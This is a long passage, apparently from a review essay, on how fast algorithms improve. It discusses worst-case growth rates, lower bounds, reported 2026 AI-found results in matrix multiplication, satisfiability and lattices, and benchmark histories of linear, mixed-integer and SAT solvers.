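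The survey also covers only exact algorithms and measures them by their worst case. Using the worst case avoids having to decide which inputs are typical, and researchers report it more often than any other measure. But an algorithm can do much better in practice than its worst case suggests, as Cruz-Mejía and Letchford note for maximum flow. The fastest general-purpose programs for that problem still used the 1986 idea of pushing flow from node to node long after others had found methods with better growth rates. The survey also leaves out gains from spreading the same work over several processors, which can greatly reduce the time a user waits for an answer.

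The effect of drawing problems from textbooks is harder to judge. Textbook authors like instructive solutions, and a problem that several people have solved in increasingly clever ways makes a better chapter than one on which nobody has made progress. This would make progress look faster than it is across all problems. But textbooks are slow to include new fields, where improvement may be fastest.

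The grouping of algorithms into families seems to matter less. The earlier draft used 128 families and put 25 sorting algorithms in a single family, while the published version has a separate comparison-sorting family of 18. In the draft, 17, 30 and 45 percent of families improved faster than hardware at the three input sizes, and 13 percent were in the fastest group. The medians were the same in both versions. However, both versions draw on the same 57 textbooks, so their agreement is not evidence that those textbooks are representative.

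### Constant factors and algorithms nobody can use

Growth rates leave out constant factors. If new algorithms typically had better growth rates but much larger constants, the survey would exaggerate their benefit. Only 11 percent of the papers state how many steps their algorithm needs, so Sherry and Thompson worked out the other counts from the published descriptions where they could. Counting sort, for example, has a growth rate of n, but its description contains four loops that each run through n entries, so it takes 4n steps.

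Sherry and Thompson worked out the constants for the first and last algorithms in 65 percent of the families. For n = 1 million, the improvement was nearly the same whether or not the constants were included. In the families that went from exponential growth to a power of n, the constants fell by 28 percent on average. These results are reassuring for most algorithms, but Sherry and Thompson acknowledge that the most complicated algorithms are both the hardest to analyze this way and the most likely to have large constants. The missing 35 percent may therefore have larger constants than the rest.

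The survey's main example is matrix multiplication. Matrices are rectangular tables of numbers, and the ordinary way of multiplying two tables with N rows and N columns takes about N³ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen divided each matrix into four blocks and found a way to combine them with seven block multiplications instead of eight. Applying the same method to the blocks, then to the blocks within them, and so on, reduces the total to about N^2.81. For N = 10,000, that is about a sixth as many multiplications, though it requires more additions.

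Later researchers lowered the exponent much further in theory. The constants in Coppersmith and Winograd's 1990 algorithm and its successors are so large that Sherry and Thompson knew of no working implementation of any of them. Decades of refinement had brought the exponent down to about 2.371 by October 2026, when OpenAI announced a proof that it is at most 9/4, or 2.25. The proof showed that suitable algorithms exist but did not construct one. Before the end of the month, *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) and *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) had each supplied an explicit algorithm.

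Like Strassen, Pass uses a fixed scheme that multiplies blocks with fewer multiplications, then applies the same scheme to the blocks themselves. Strassen's scheme divides a matrix into a 2×2 grid of blocks, but an exponent close to 2.25 requires a vast number of blocks, and the matrices must be even larger before the scheme saves any work. Pass therefore calls the algorithm "galactic". Even if the constant factors were equal, lowering the exponent from 2.371 to 2.25 would reduce the work only threefold for N = 10,000.

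In November 2026, OpenAI released a paper claiming to prove that no algorithm for multiplying matrices can have an exponent below 9/4. Maier (2026) explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that many researchers had expected the true value to be 2, since the product of two N×N matrices has only N² entries. OpenAI says it has also formalised the result for algorithms that add, subtract and multiply but do not divide, using Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Strassen had shown in 1973 that division does not lower the exponent for ordinary numbers. The best known exponent had fallen from about 2.371 to 2.25 within weeks, after moving very little for decades. The survey's rule counts this drop as a new generation, although it has not improved matrix multiplication in practice.

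Large logarithmic factors, like large constants, can make an algorithm with a lower growth rate slower at practical sizes. *Combinatorial Maximum Flow via Weighted Push-Relabel on Shortcut Graphs* (2025) presents a maximum-flow algorithm whose running time grows as n²·(log n)¹⁹·log U. For a million nodes, (log n)¹⁹ is about 5 × 10²⁴ with logarithms to base 2. On a dense network, where the number of edges m is close to n², an older method that takes m·n steps needs about n³. By these formulas, the newer method is faster only above roughly 10⁴⁰ nodes. The newer method's formula is only an upper limit, so its actual running times may be much shorter, but a user cannot choose between the two algorithms by growth rate alone.

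The survey's data end in 2019, so its count of generations is already too low for some families. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a list of work by an unreleased OpenAI model, included many newer results as of 7 October 2026. Among them were lower growth rates for matrix multiplication, whole-number multiplication and the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its component frequencies. The list also included a method that takes about 2^(0.49n) steps for subset sum, the problem of deciding whether some of n given numbers add up to a target. Sherry and Thompson's rule would not count the subset sum method as an improvement, because the number of steps still grows exponentially. Families averaged 1.44 improvements in up to eighty years, so the record to 2019 gave no reason to expect several of them to advance in the same few weeks.

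### Memory use

An algorithm can also improve by needing less memory. *How fast are algorithms reducing the demands on memory?* (Rome, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) applies the earlier survey's methods to memory use. It covers more than 800 algorithms in 118 families, rather than 113, because the researchers split up some ambiguous cases. It measures working memory, the storage an algorithm needs beyond its input and output. Only 14 percent of the papers that introduced an algorithm had analysed this, and later work covered another 9 percent, so the researchers derived most of the figures themselves.

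In nearly 80 percent of the families, no later algorithm had a better growth rate for memory than the first. The count of generations is therefore even lower for memory than for speed. Much of this lack of improvement is harmless, since many first algorithms already used little memory. For 84 percent of the problems, the best known algorithm needs working memory that grows no faster than the input. Maximum flow is among the exceptions. Its memory use grows as the square of the input size, so an input of size 64,000 fills the 32 gigabytes of an ordinary computer if every stored number takes 64 bits.

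The 20 percent of families that improved compare well with hardware. Rome and colleagues estimate that since 2000 the access speed of DRAM, the standard type of computer memory, has risen by only 3 percent a year, and its capacity by 24 percent. At all three input sizes, the algorithms that improved did so faster than access speed, and most also improved faster than capacity. Access speed is easy to outpace, though, and one discovery in fifty years is enough to do it. Over that time, growth of 3 percent a year amounts to less than a fivefold gain, whereas a single advance from n² to n saves a factor of a thousand even when n is only a thousand.

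Speed and memory can also conflict. In 17 percent of the families, no single algorithm is best at both, and this share has grown by about 1.8 percentage points per decade. For the maximum subarray problem, Shamos's 1978 method was faster than Grenander's but needed slightly more memory, so the choice depended on which resource was scarcer. Kadane's 1982 method then matched or beat both methods in speed and in memory. Where nobody has found such a method, an algorithm that counts as a new generation because it is faster may be worse for a user who is short of memory.

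## Why advances become rarer: easy ideas used up, or limits reached

In *A Metastudy of Algorithm Lower Bounds*, Liu (2021) tried to explain a decline that Sherry and Thompson found in their 113 families. In the 1970s, 33 percent of the families known at the time gained an algorithm with a better growth rate. That share fell steadily to 7 percent in the 2010s. Seven percent of 113 is only about eight families, so each decade's figure is rough, but the fall from 33 percent is too large to attribute to chance.

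Three explanations are plausible, and they make different predictions:

- Easy ideas came first. Advances should then become rarer or smaller even where better algorithms exist, and each should take more effort, as Bloom and colleagues found for chips. A searcher with new techniques or much more patience should still find something.
- The best algorithms have reached their limits. Improvement should then stop in families whose growth rate matches a lower bound and carry on elsewhere. Where it has stopped, no searcher can do better.
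- Researchers moved to other kinds of algorithm. Exact algorithms that run one step at a time should then improve less often while approximate or parallel ones improve more often, and the neglected families should still have gains left in them.

### How many families have reached a limit

Liu looked up the best lower bound for each family and compared it with the growth rate of the best algorithm. If the best algorithm takes n⁴ steps and the lower bound is n², for example, the gap is n². In 64 percent of the families Liu found no gap apart from constant factors, so no later algorithm can have a better growth rate. In another 15 percent the gap grew more slowly than n. At most 4 of the 113 families still had room for an exponential improvement like the one for optimal search trees in 1971.

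Algorithms for matrix chain multiplication have progressed from brute force to a proven limit. The problem is to find the order of multiplying a row of matrices that needs the fewest scalar multiplications. Every order gives the same answer, but the number of multiplications varies because multiplying a p×q matrix by a q×r matrix takes p·q·r of them. In Liu's example, A is 6×5, B is 5×8 and C is 8×4. Multiplying A by B first takes 6·5·8 + 6·8·4 = 432 multiplications, while multiplying B by C first takes 5·8·4 + 6·5·4 = 280.

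Trying every order takes exponential time, and a chain of 20 matrices has about 1.8 billion orders. In 1973, Godbole applied dynamic programming, a technique Richard Bellman had invented twenty years earlier, in which a program solves small parts of a problem once and reuses the answers. In any order, the last multiplication joins a left part of the chain to a right part, and the whole can use the least arithmetic only if each part does too. A program can therefore work up from short stretches of the chain to long ones, storing the least arithmetic needed for each. A chain of n matrices has about n²/2 stretches, each with up to n places to split it, so the work grows as n³.

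Hu and Shing reduced this to n·log n in the early 1980s by treating the problem as cutting a polygon into triangles. For a chain of 1,000 matrices, their method takes about 100,000 times fewer steps, ignoring constants. About ten years later Ramanan proved a lower bound of n·log n, and in 1995 Bradford and colleagues proved it more directly. The family had two large advances within a decade, and the lower bound rules out another.

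Researchers took much longer to find a matching lower bound for sequence alignment. The task is to find the smallest number of single-character edits that turn one string into another. For example, two insertions turn PREDICTION into PREDILECTION. Biologists use the same calculation to compare DNA. An algorithm that Vintsyuk published in 1968 takes about n² steps for two strings of length n. Methods of this type fill in a table with one cell for each pair of opening segments, and work out each cell from three of its neighbours. The best lower bound stood at n·log n from 1972 until 2015, when two teams independently raised it to n². The algorithm family had looked stalled for 47 years, but it now appeared to have been at its limit since 1968.

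### Limits that rest on conjectures

However, the two 2015 proofs assumed the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH), which nobody had proved. About 15 percent of the lower bounds in Liu's study depend on a similar unproved conjecture, including every bound from after the 2000s.

SETH concerns satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to n variables makes a logical formula true. Trying every assignment takes about 2ⁿ steps. The hypothesis is that any fixed reduction in the exponent, such as to 2^(0.99n) steps, becomes impossible once the formula's clauses are long enough. The 2015 teams showed that an alignment algorithm with an exponent below 2 would lead to a satisfiability algorithm faster than SETH allows.

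SETH turned out to be false. In October 2026, OpenAI and then Anthropic released proofs that even a weaker hypothesis, ETH, is false. ETH held that formulas with n variables and three variables per clause need at least 2^(cn) steps for some constant c above zero. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow describes the result in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. For any fixed clause length, OpenAI's algorithm needs about 2^(n·log log n/√(log n)) steps, up to a constant in the exponent. That exponent grows more slowly than n, so for every c above zero, the number of steps falls below 2^(cn) once n is large enough. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) noted that a simpler refutation had appeared by late November.

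Sequence alignment may still need n² steps because, as Fortnow points out, the failure of a hypothesis does not make its consequences false. But the proof relied on that hypothesis, so the lower bound is back at n·log n. In Liu's categories, the family would move only from "optimal" to the 15 percent with a gap smaller than n. That category is rather broad, since for strings of a million characters the gap between n² and n·log n is a factor of 50,000. Liu's description of more than three-quarters of the families as close to optimal is therefore generous.

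Liu's entry for maximum flow is more puzzling. It lists a lower bound of n², also conditional on SETH, where n is the input size, but Chen and colleagues' 2022 algorithm takes only slightly more steps than there are links. If the bound applied to the ordinary problem, that algorithm would have refuted SETH four years early, so the bound probably applies to a harder variant or is stated with a different measure of size.

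The other conjecture in Liu's study is that P ≠ NP. P contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some power of n. NP contains the problems whose solutions it can check in polynomial time. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as everything in NP, so if P ≠ NP, no algorithm can solve one in polynomial time. Liu counts NP-hard problems as having matching bounds, but the conjecture rules out only polynomial-time algorithms. It still allows faster algorithms that take more than polynomial time, such as the new satisfiability algorithm.

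Liu reports 50 families whose matching bounds are powers of n or close to them, and 22 with exponential bounds on both sides. Counting both groups gives 72 of 113 families, or 64 percent, while counting only the first gives 44 percent. Rome and colleagues still gave 64 percent in December 2025, but in May 2026 Li and colleagues, from the same research group, put the share at "around half", citing Liu's thesis and a later working paper. Treating NP-hard problems more strictly would give a figure near that, though the revision may have had other causes.

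For many algorithm families, the only known lower bound is the trivial one, that an algorithm has to read its input. Some of these families may have reached their limits without anyone being able to prove it, as researchers believed was true of sequence alignment.

As a rough calculation, suppose that 64 percent of families could no longer improve in the 2010s and that the other 36 percent improved as often as families did in the 1970s, when 33 percent improved. Then about 12 percent of all families would have improved in the 2010s, or about 17 percent if only half had reached their limits. The actual share was 7 percent. The calculation also overstates the effect of limits, because some families had already reached theirs by the 1970s, so more than 33 percent of those that could still improve did so. NP-hard problems belong among the families that could no longer improve, because Sherry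 and Thompson's count ignores moves from one exponential growth rate to another. Limits probably account for a large part of the decline, but families with room for improvement have also been improving less often.

### Researchers who changed direction

Some of the missing advances in exact algorithms may have come in approximate ones instead. Li and colleagues describe exact, parallel and approximate algorithms as arriving in successive waves. They found that approximation brought improvements for 8 to 12 percent of their 118 problems in every decade since the 1970s. In the 2010s, 7 percent of the problems gained a better exact algorithm, so even with no overlap, at most 19 percent improved in either way. The shift to approximation therefore offset at most part of the decline.

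Approximation helps with few problems, but the gains can be enormous. Set cover, for example, is the problem of choosing the fewest sets that together contain every item, such as the fewest depots that can serve every town. Exact algorithms take exponential time, but an approximate one takes about n² steps if the answer can be up to roughly log n times larger than necessary. The gain is modest for finding the shortest paths between all pairs of nodes in a network whose links are equally long. An algorithm from 1999 reduces the work from V³ steps for V nodes to about V^2.5·√(log V), but its routes can be up to two links too long. For a thousand nodes, it takes about a tenth as many steps.

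Overall, about a fifth of the problems have gained substantially. Sixty of the 118 have no approximate algorithm, often because they require a yes-or-no answer, which cannot be nearly right. More than half of the problems have parallel algorithms, for which Li and colleagues report typical speed-ups of 10 to 100 times on a personal computer and about a million on a supercomputer. However, spreading the work over many processors does not reduce the total computation.

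Researchers who move from exact to approximate algorithms can reach another barrier. In October 2026 OpenAI released a proof of Subhash Khot's Unique Games Conjecture. Aaronson (2026) explains in *The Mathocalypse* that the conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, it is NP-hard to get even a slightly better approximation than semidefinite programming, a standard technique, already gives.

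Researchers may have left exact algorithms to follow new applications and new machines, or because the problems were finished or too hard. In the second case, the slowdown caused the move. Memory use is more likely to have been really neglected. Few papers analyse it, and Rome and colleagues name ten families in which they expect savings once researchers pay attention.

### Davis's plateau

The idea that easy gains come first matches many researchers' experience. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist, described this pattern in language and vision research in an email that Grace reproduces. A trivial method does surprisingly well. For instance, linking each pronoun to the most recent word it could refer to is right about 75 or 80 percent of the time. Moderate work then brings a clear improvement, and huge datasets, statistics and machine learning add somewhat more. After that, researchers can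 only push the same techniques harder, for steadily smaller returns.

Davis recalled a machine translation researcher who had scored 0.37 on BLEU, a measure of how closely a translation resembles human ones, when competitors had 0.35. The gain seemed small to him, but an expert colleague told him that two points were really hard to get. He also compared programs that extract facts from news stories. A graduate student's 1979 program got about 40 percent of the facts right, and systems some 35 years later scored in the mid-60s, although Davis warned that the figures came from different tests. He had concluded in a 2012 paper that software for most such tasks "tends to plateau out at a level considerably below human abilities".

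The plateau in vision was already ending. In October 2012, Geoffrey Hinton's team won the ImageNet competition in image recognition with an error rate of 15 percent, while everyone else had about 25 percent. Davis mentioned a startling success by Hinton as an exception to his pattern. Neural networks later replaced the techniques of Davis's last stage in both fields, and by 2026 AI models that had grown out of language research were proving open theorems. His stages describe fairly well how returns diminish within one approach, but the level at which progress stalled depended on the approach, not the problem. Nobody could have predicted from two-point gains in BLEU when a better approach would arrive.

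The winning idea was not new either. The team had used Yann LeCun's earlier work on convolutional networks, and LeCun attributed the victory to a very efficient program for graphics chips. The program could train a network in about a week on one machine, so the team could spend eight months trying out variations. A known idea may therefore yield little until hardware improves enough to make use of it, so a long period of small gains does not mean that ideas have run out.

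### What AI systems found that people had missed

AI systems offer a further test, because they can search for algorithms in places where people had stopped finding any. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve uses language models to propose changes to a program and automatic tests to select the better versions. In May 2025, the company announced that the system had found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. Strassen's 1969 scheme, applied twice, takes 7 × 7 = 49. When applied repeatedly to smaller and smaller blocks, the new scheme needs about 13 percent fewer multiplications than Strassen's for matrices with 10,000 rows. It would not count as a new generation in Sherry and Thompson's survey, because algorithms with much lower exponents already existed on paper. Still, nobody had found it in the 56 years after Strassen's scheme, even though it is short enough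 to check easily.

Much larger results followed in October 2026. OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that solved 372 open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, according to Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026). Later that month, Anthropic's AI lowered two growth rates that many researchers had thought final, as Gasarch recounts in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026). One was for 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether any three of n numbers add up to zero. The other was for all-pairs shortest paths in networks whose links have whole-number lengths. The table shows what these and two other new growth rates would save at n = 1 million if constant factors stayed the same. For matrices, n is the number of rows.

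| Problem | Earlier growth rate | New growth rate | Saving at n = 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3SUM | n² | n^1.9992 | about 1% |
| All-pairs shortest paths | n³ | n^2.9995 | about 0.7% |
| Matrix multiplication | n^2.371 | n^2.25 | about 80% |
| Satisfiability, three variables per clause | 2^(cn) | 2^(n·log log n/√(log n)) | none |

Even the 80 percent saving for matrices is theoretical, because constant factors do not stay the same. The satisfiability algorithm saves nothing on any input that a computer could store. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated from the algorithm's parameters that it tries every possibility on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses.

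For practical computing, then, these advances have changed almost nothing. They matter more as evidence about why progress had slowed. In a draft from about two years earlier, Gasarch had asked why people believed that nobody could improve on n² for 3SUM by even a small power of n. The main reason he gave was that many people had tried and failed, which he acknowledged was not mathematical evidence. People who base a conjecture on failed attempts are treating an algorithm that is hard to find as one that doesn't exist. In these cases, better algorithms did exist, but people had not found them. Each of the two problems is tied to between 15 and 20 others, so the algorithms for those improve as well.

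Anthropic's work on lattices, released on 30 November 2026, concerns problems on which real security systems depend. A lattice is a regular grid of points, usually in hundreds of dimensions. Some problems about lattices seem so hard that cryptographers use them to protect data against future quantum computers. Some systems use lattices with extra algebraic structure because this allows shorter keys. The AI found a quantum algorithm for some of these structured problems that needs a quasi-polynomial amount of computation, which grows faster than any polynomial but far slower than an exponential. Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, written just before the paper came out, called it a huge development but no imminent danger. He later added a caveat, reported in Tsai (2026), *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*, that the computation also grows exponentially with the lattice's rank.

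An expert panel Anthropic had briefed reached a similar view in the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). Against the current American standards, the new method would need vastly more computation than the best earlier attacks, which are themselves far from feasible. This is because the standards increase security by raising the rank while keeping n fixed, and the new algorithm's advantage appears as n grows. The panel expects improvements soon but does not know whether they will reduce the computation needed to break real systems, and it recommends continuing the move to post-quantum cryptography. Anthropic also reported that it had found no better quantum attack on mainstream systems that use unstructured lattices, and some of its other results strengthen the theory behind those systems.

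New searchers have therefore found both better algorithms and new evidence of limits, but more often they have found nothing. Fortnow notes that OpenAI's AI solved fewer than 10 percent of the problems it received. A failed attempt may mean the problem is beyond the current system or that no better algorithm exists, and published successes do not show which. CIRG has asked AI companies to publish what they tried against each cryptographic system, what withstood the attempts and how much effort they made. Similar records for ordinary algorithm families would show whether the remaining gaps shrink as search effort grows.

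## Optimisation and logic solvers: many improvements, unevenly spread

Sherry and Thompson's survey covers only worst-case growth rates, so it leaves out most of the progress in solvers. A solver is a program that combines many techniques to handle a whole class of practical problems, such as airline scheduling or factory planning. A new version can be several times faster on its users' problems even if its worst case is unchanged. Companies have sold solvers for decades, and researchers can run old and new versions on the same computer, which makes separating algorithmic progress from hardware progress easier than in most fields.

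### What solvers do

Linear programming means finding the best values for a set of quantities when the goal and all the limits are weighted sums. Suppose a factory makes three products in amounts x₁, x₂ and x₃. Its profit is 3x₁ + 2x₂ + 2x₃, and its equipment imposes the limits x₁ + x₃ ≤ 8, x₁ + x₂ ≤ 7 and x₁ + 2x₂ ≤ 12. Robert Bixby, who co-founded the solver company CPLEX in 1988 and later headed its competitor Gurobi, uses these numbers in *Solving Linear and Integer Programs* to explain the simplex method, which George Dantzig invented in 1947. The amounts that satisfy the limits form a solid with flat faces, and at least one of its corners gives the highest possible profit. The simplex method starts at a corner and keeps moving to a better neighbouring one until there is none. Here it goes from (0, 0, 0), with a profit of 0, to (7, 0, 0) with 21, (7, 0, 1) with 23 and finally (2, 5,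 6) with 28.

Real problems can have millions of quantities, so a solver's speed depends on how it chooses the next corner and how efficiently it does the arithmetic. Modern solvers can instead use the dual simplex method, which works on a mirror-image version of the problem with the same optimum, or barrier methods, which move through the interior of the solid rather than along its edges.

In mixed-integer programming, some of the quantities must be whole numbers. An airline, for example, cannot assign 3.5 aircraft to a route. The basic method, branch-and-bound, first ignores this requirement and solves the problem as a linear program. If the answer is 3.5 aircraft, it splits the problem into one version with at most 3 and another with at least 4, and repeats the process on each. It drops any branch that cannot beat the best whole-number solution found so far. The number of branches can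 still become enormous, so solvers also use cutting planes, which are extra constraints that exclude fractional answers but no whole-number ones, and presolve routines, which simplify the problem before the search begins.

One such technique can determine whether a solver finishes one problem and have no effect on another. In an example adapted from *Computational Progress in Linear and Mixed Integer Programming* (Bixby, 2015), the task is to maximise x + y, where x and y are whole numbers, possibly negative, and 2x + 2y ≤ 1. Plain branch-and-bound never finishes, because each split only moves the fraction from one variable to the other. A solver that first divides the constraint by 2 finishes immediately, because this gives x + y ≤ 0.5, and a sum of whole numbers that is at most 0.5 is at most 0.

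Solvers have improved mainly by accumulating techniques. According to *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold and colleagues, 2022), most newer techniques exploit a special structure in some problems or fix a weakness on a particular class of problems. Techniques also make each other more effective. For example, if one presolve step removes some variables, the next may be able to remove more.

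*A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (Fichte, Hecher and Szeider, 2020) outlines a similar history for satisfiability (SAT) solvers. In the early 1990s, the leading programs guessed a value for one variable, worked out the consequences, and backtracked when they met a contradiction. In the late 1990s, new solvers also recorded the reason for each contradiction as an extra clause in the formula, so that the search would not repeat the mistake. Developers have since added better preprocessing, frequent restarts, rules for discarding recorded clauses that no longer help, and new ways of choosing the next variable.

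### Grace's six domains

Solvers make up two of the six domains that Grace examined in 2013 as a visiting fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. These two were satisfiability and operations research, which includes linear and mixed-integer programming. The others were game playing, factoring, physics simulation and machine learning. Where she could not compare algorithms directly, she subtracted a rough estimate of hardware's contribution from the total improvement. She concluded that gains from algorithms were mostly incremental and had been 50 to 100 percent as large as those from hardware.

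Grace warned that such figures are probably optimistic because people write about algorithms that have improved dramatically, some of them to make a case for funding or for their field. In her own sample, other authors had picked the physics simulations afterwards to show what software could do, and mixed-integer programming had attracted attention because of its speed-ups. She trusted competitions more than retrospective comparisons, and problems singled out early more than those chosen after they had improved. AI Impacts' page *Trends in algorithmic progress* repeats her estimate with "low confidence".

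### A problem solved 43 million times faster

Her warning applies to the best-known number in this debate, which appeared in *Designing a Digital Future*, a 2010 report by President Obama's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. Under the heading "Progress in Algorithms Beats Moore's Law", the council cited Martin Grötschel, a German optimisation expert, who had observed that a production-planning problem would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 but took about a minute in 2003. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000 in this 43-million-fold improvement, and better algorithms for about 43,000. The New York Times brought the figure to a wider public, according to insideHPC's *When Better Code Beats Moore's Law* (2011).

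StorageMojo's *Will algorithms leap Moore's wall* (2011) soon called the council's argument "wishful thinking", because a better algorithm speeds up one application while a faster processor speeds up nearly all of them. In a 2012 forum discussion, *Does progress in algorithms beat progress in hardware*, a contributor objected, as Sherry and Thompson later did, that the evidence covered only one kind of problem. The evidence was even narrower than that, since the figure described one problem over one period, and either could have been unusually good.

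The figure apparently goes back to a test that Bixby began on 13 November 2002. He used a 2-gigahertz Pentium 4 to solve a planning problem with 401,640 constraints and 1,584,000 variables. The 1988 version of CPLEX took 29.8 days. On the same machine, the 1997 version took 1.5 hours and the 2003 version took 59.1 seconds, about 43,500 times faster than the 1988 version.

The 82 years on a 1988 computer can't have been measured, since the run would not finish until 2070. The figure seems to be the 29.8 days multiplied by 1,000, so the hardware factor is an estimate, while the algorithmic factor was measured. The slides also name the algorithm as Dantzig's simplex method of 1947, so the gain came from better ways of carrying out an old method. The gain was spread fairly evenly, with speed doubling about once a year both before and after 1997.

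### Linear programming: a fast period between two slow ones

Bixby also timed different methods and versions on hundreds of real linear programs. He took the geometric mean of the ratios of their running times, which keeps a few huge speed-ups from dominating the average. *A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation* (Bixby 2012) reports an average speed-up between 1988 and 2004 of 3,300-fold from algorithms and 1,600-fold from hardware. The planning problem's speed-up from algorithms was about 13 times the average. Even the average is somewhat generous, because it compares one method at the start with the fastest of three methods for each problem at the end.

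An airline problem from the late 1980s shows how some of these gains came about. It had only 4,420 constraints and 6,711 variables, but people regarded it as unsolvable, and United Airlines promised to buy Cray computers if anyone could solve it. Bixby (2022) recounts in *Linear Programming* that the first version of CPLEX ran for seven hours on a Cray without finding even one solution that met the constraints. After a fix for one cause of stalling, CPLEX could solve the problem, but slowly. A competing barrier program then solved it in 20 minutes, and a Cray employee recommended giving up on the simplex method. Bixby instead tried the dual simplex method, then changed its rule for choosing the next corner. When he later timed the methods on one workstation, the original simplex method took 27,765 seconds, the barrier method 1,400, the dual method 2,440, and the dual method with the new rule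 273, about a hundred times faster than the original.

Progress varied as much by period as by problem. The basic simplex programs of the early 1970s had hardly changed by the mid-1980s, and Bixby recalls a general feeling that they had reached their final form. A theoretical discovery by Narendra Karmarkar in 1984 helped to end the stall. Leonid Khachiyan had shown in 1979 that a linear program can always be solved in polynomial time, but his method was of little practical use. Karmarkar's method worked in practice, and its worst-case running time grew more slowly with problem size. It led to the barrier methods, and the renewed interest in the field prompted people to improve the simplex method as well.

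After 2004, Bixby again saw no significant improvement in algorithms until about 2015, and then roughly a threefold gain on large problems by 2022. The 3,300-fold gain of the sixteen years before 2004 averages 66 percent a year. Extending that rate from 2004 to 2015 would have predicted a further gain of about 260-fold, but there was almost none. A forecast that extended the quiet years from 1985 would have missed the 3,300-fold gain altogether.

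### Mixed-integer programming: two large jumps and a steady average

Progress in mixed-integer programming lasted longer. In late 2007, Bixby ran twelve versions of CPLEX, released from 1991 onwards, on 1,892 real problems, using identical computers and a limit of 30,000 seconds per problem. Most versions were clearly faster than the one before. The two largest gains were a speed-up of about 5.5 times, due to the mature dual simplex method, and one of more than 10 times in 1998. Multiplying all the steps together gives a speed-up of over 29,000 times, or about 15 doublings, and the two largest steps account for about 6 of those.

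The 1998 jump came from existing ideas rather than a new discovery. Researchers had been publishing ways to solve these problems for thirty years, and in the 1980s two teams modified commercial solvers and showed that some of these ideas worked. The companies kept their basic methods because the programs of the 1970s had been so effective. CPLEX's developers then set out to include as many of these ideas as possible in one release, so work that had accumulated gradually reached users all at once. An outsider could not have predicted the release date, but anyone who compared the research literature with the products could have seen that a large gain was available.

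The record nevertheless looks regular over two decades. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) replotted Bixby's results by release date, added Gurobi's, and found that speed doubled every 13 months for 21 years. Hernandez and Brown attribute some of the smoothness to averaging over many problems of different difficulty. They caution that Bixby ran a company that sold solvers, and that they knew of no related field with faster measured progress over the period.

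The rate is less certain than the smooth line makes it look. Koch and colleagues cite a study by Lodi, who compared the same 1991 and 2007 versions of CPLEX directly on 1,734 problems. He found an average speed-up of 68, or a doubling every 2.6 years, whereas Bixby's chain of comparisons gave 29,000. The time limit probably explains much of the difference. The 1991 version solved only 15 percent of the problems within 30,000 seconds, and if each failure counts as 30,000 seconds, a direct comparison understates the gain. An average speed-up of 29,000 would require nearly every problem to go from the limit to about one second. Bixby's method avoids this ceiling by leaving out, at each step, the problems that neither version could solve. In effect, it assumes that those problems sped up at the same rate as the others, which nobody has measured.

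### From 2001 to 2020

Koch and colleagues tried to avoid this difficulty by running commercial solvers from about 2001 and about 2020 on the same modern computer. They gave each solver up to 24 hours and took each generation's fastest result for every problem. They calculated speed-ups only for problems that both generations could solve. On average, better algorithms had made linear programming 9 times faster and mixed-integer programming 50 times faster, while hardware had become about 20 times faster. Measured in doublings, algorithms therefore improved about 70 percent as much as hardware for linear programming, which is within Grace's range, and about 130 percent as much for mixed-integer programming.

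The table puts these results beside the earlier ones. The yearly rates assume constant growth within each period.

| Problem class and period | Speed-up from algorithms | Average per year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, 1988–2004 | 3,300 | 66% | Bixby |
| Linear, 2004 to about 2015 | almost none | about 0% | Bixby |
| Linear, about 2001–2020 | 9 | 12% | Koch and colleagues |
| Mixed-integer, 1991–2007, chained | 29,000 | 90% | Bixby |
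| Mixed-integer, 1991–2007, direct | 68 | 30% | Lodi, in Koch and colleagues |
| Mixed-integer, 1997–2002 | 12 | 64% | earlier study in Koch and colleagues |
| Mixed-integer, 2002–2012 | 4.7 | 17% | earlier study in Koch and colleagues |
| Mixed-integer, about 2001–2020 | 50 | 22% | Koch and colleagues |

Progress in mixed-integer programming seems to have slowed after the 1998 jump, though the studies used different problems and time limits. The 50-fold figure also leaves out the largest gains. Even on the modern computer, the old solvers could not solve 149 of the 240 problems in a standard 2017 benchmark collection within a day, while the new ones needed 104 seconds on average.

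Koch and colleagues show how easily a study could inflate the measured speed-up by the way it counts such failures. If they had stopped every run after one hour and counted each failure as an hour, the average speed-up on that collection would have been 37. With the same solvers and problems, it would have been 335 with a 24-hour limit, and 8,125 with a penalty that counts each failure as a hundred times the limit. Any forecast based on a rate of solver progress therefore depends on how the problems that the old solver never finished were counted.

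Even a machine twelve times as fast would have helped the old solvers with few of these problems. In the whole study, only 14 problems took them between 2 and 24 hours, and they solved most problems either well before the limit or not at all. The improvement came from new techniques. Each new technique now helps a smaller share of problems than earlier ones did, so Koch and colleagues expect diminishing returns, although every new release was still bringing significant gains.

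*An overview of mathematical programming solvers* (2026) lists solvers that four more companies, Cardinal Operations, Alibaba, Huawei and Lenovo, have launched since 2019. Some of these already rank among the best in public benchmarks. In 2020, Koch and colleagues knew of no leading solver that used graphics processors, but the 2026 survey covers both graphics processors and AI methods among the newer techniques. Solvers that need new chips to run new algorithms will make it harder to measure algorithmic progress separately from hardware progress.

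### Satisfiability: competition results and a race between decades

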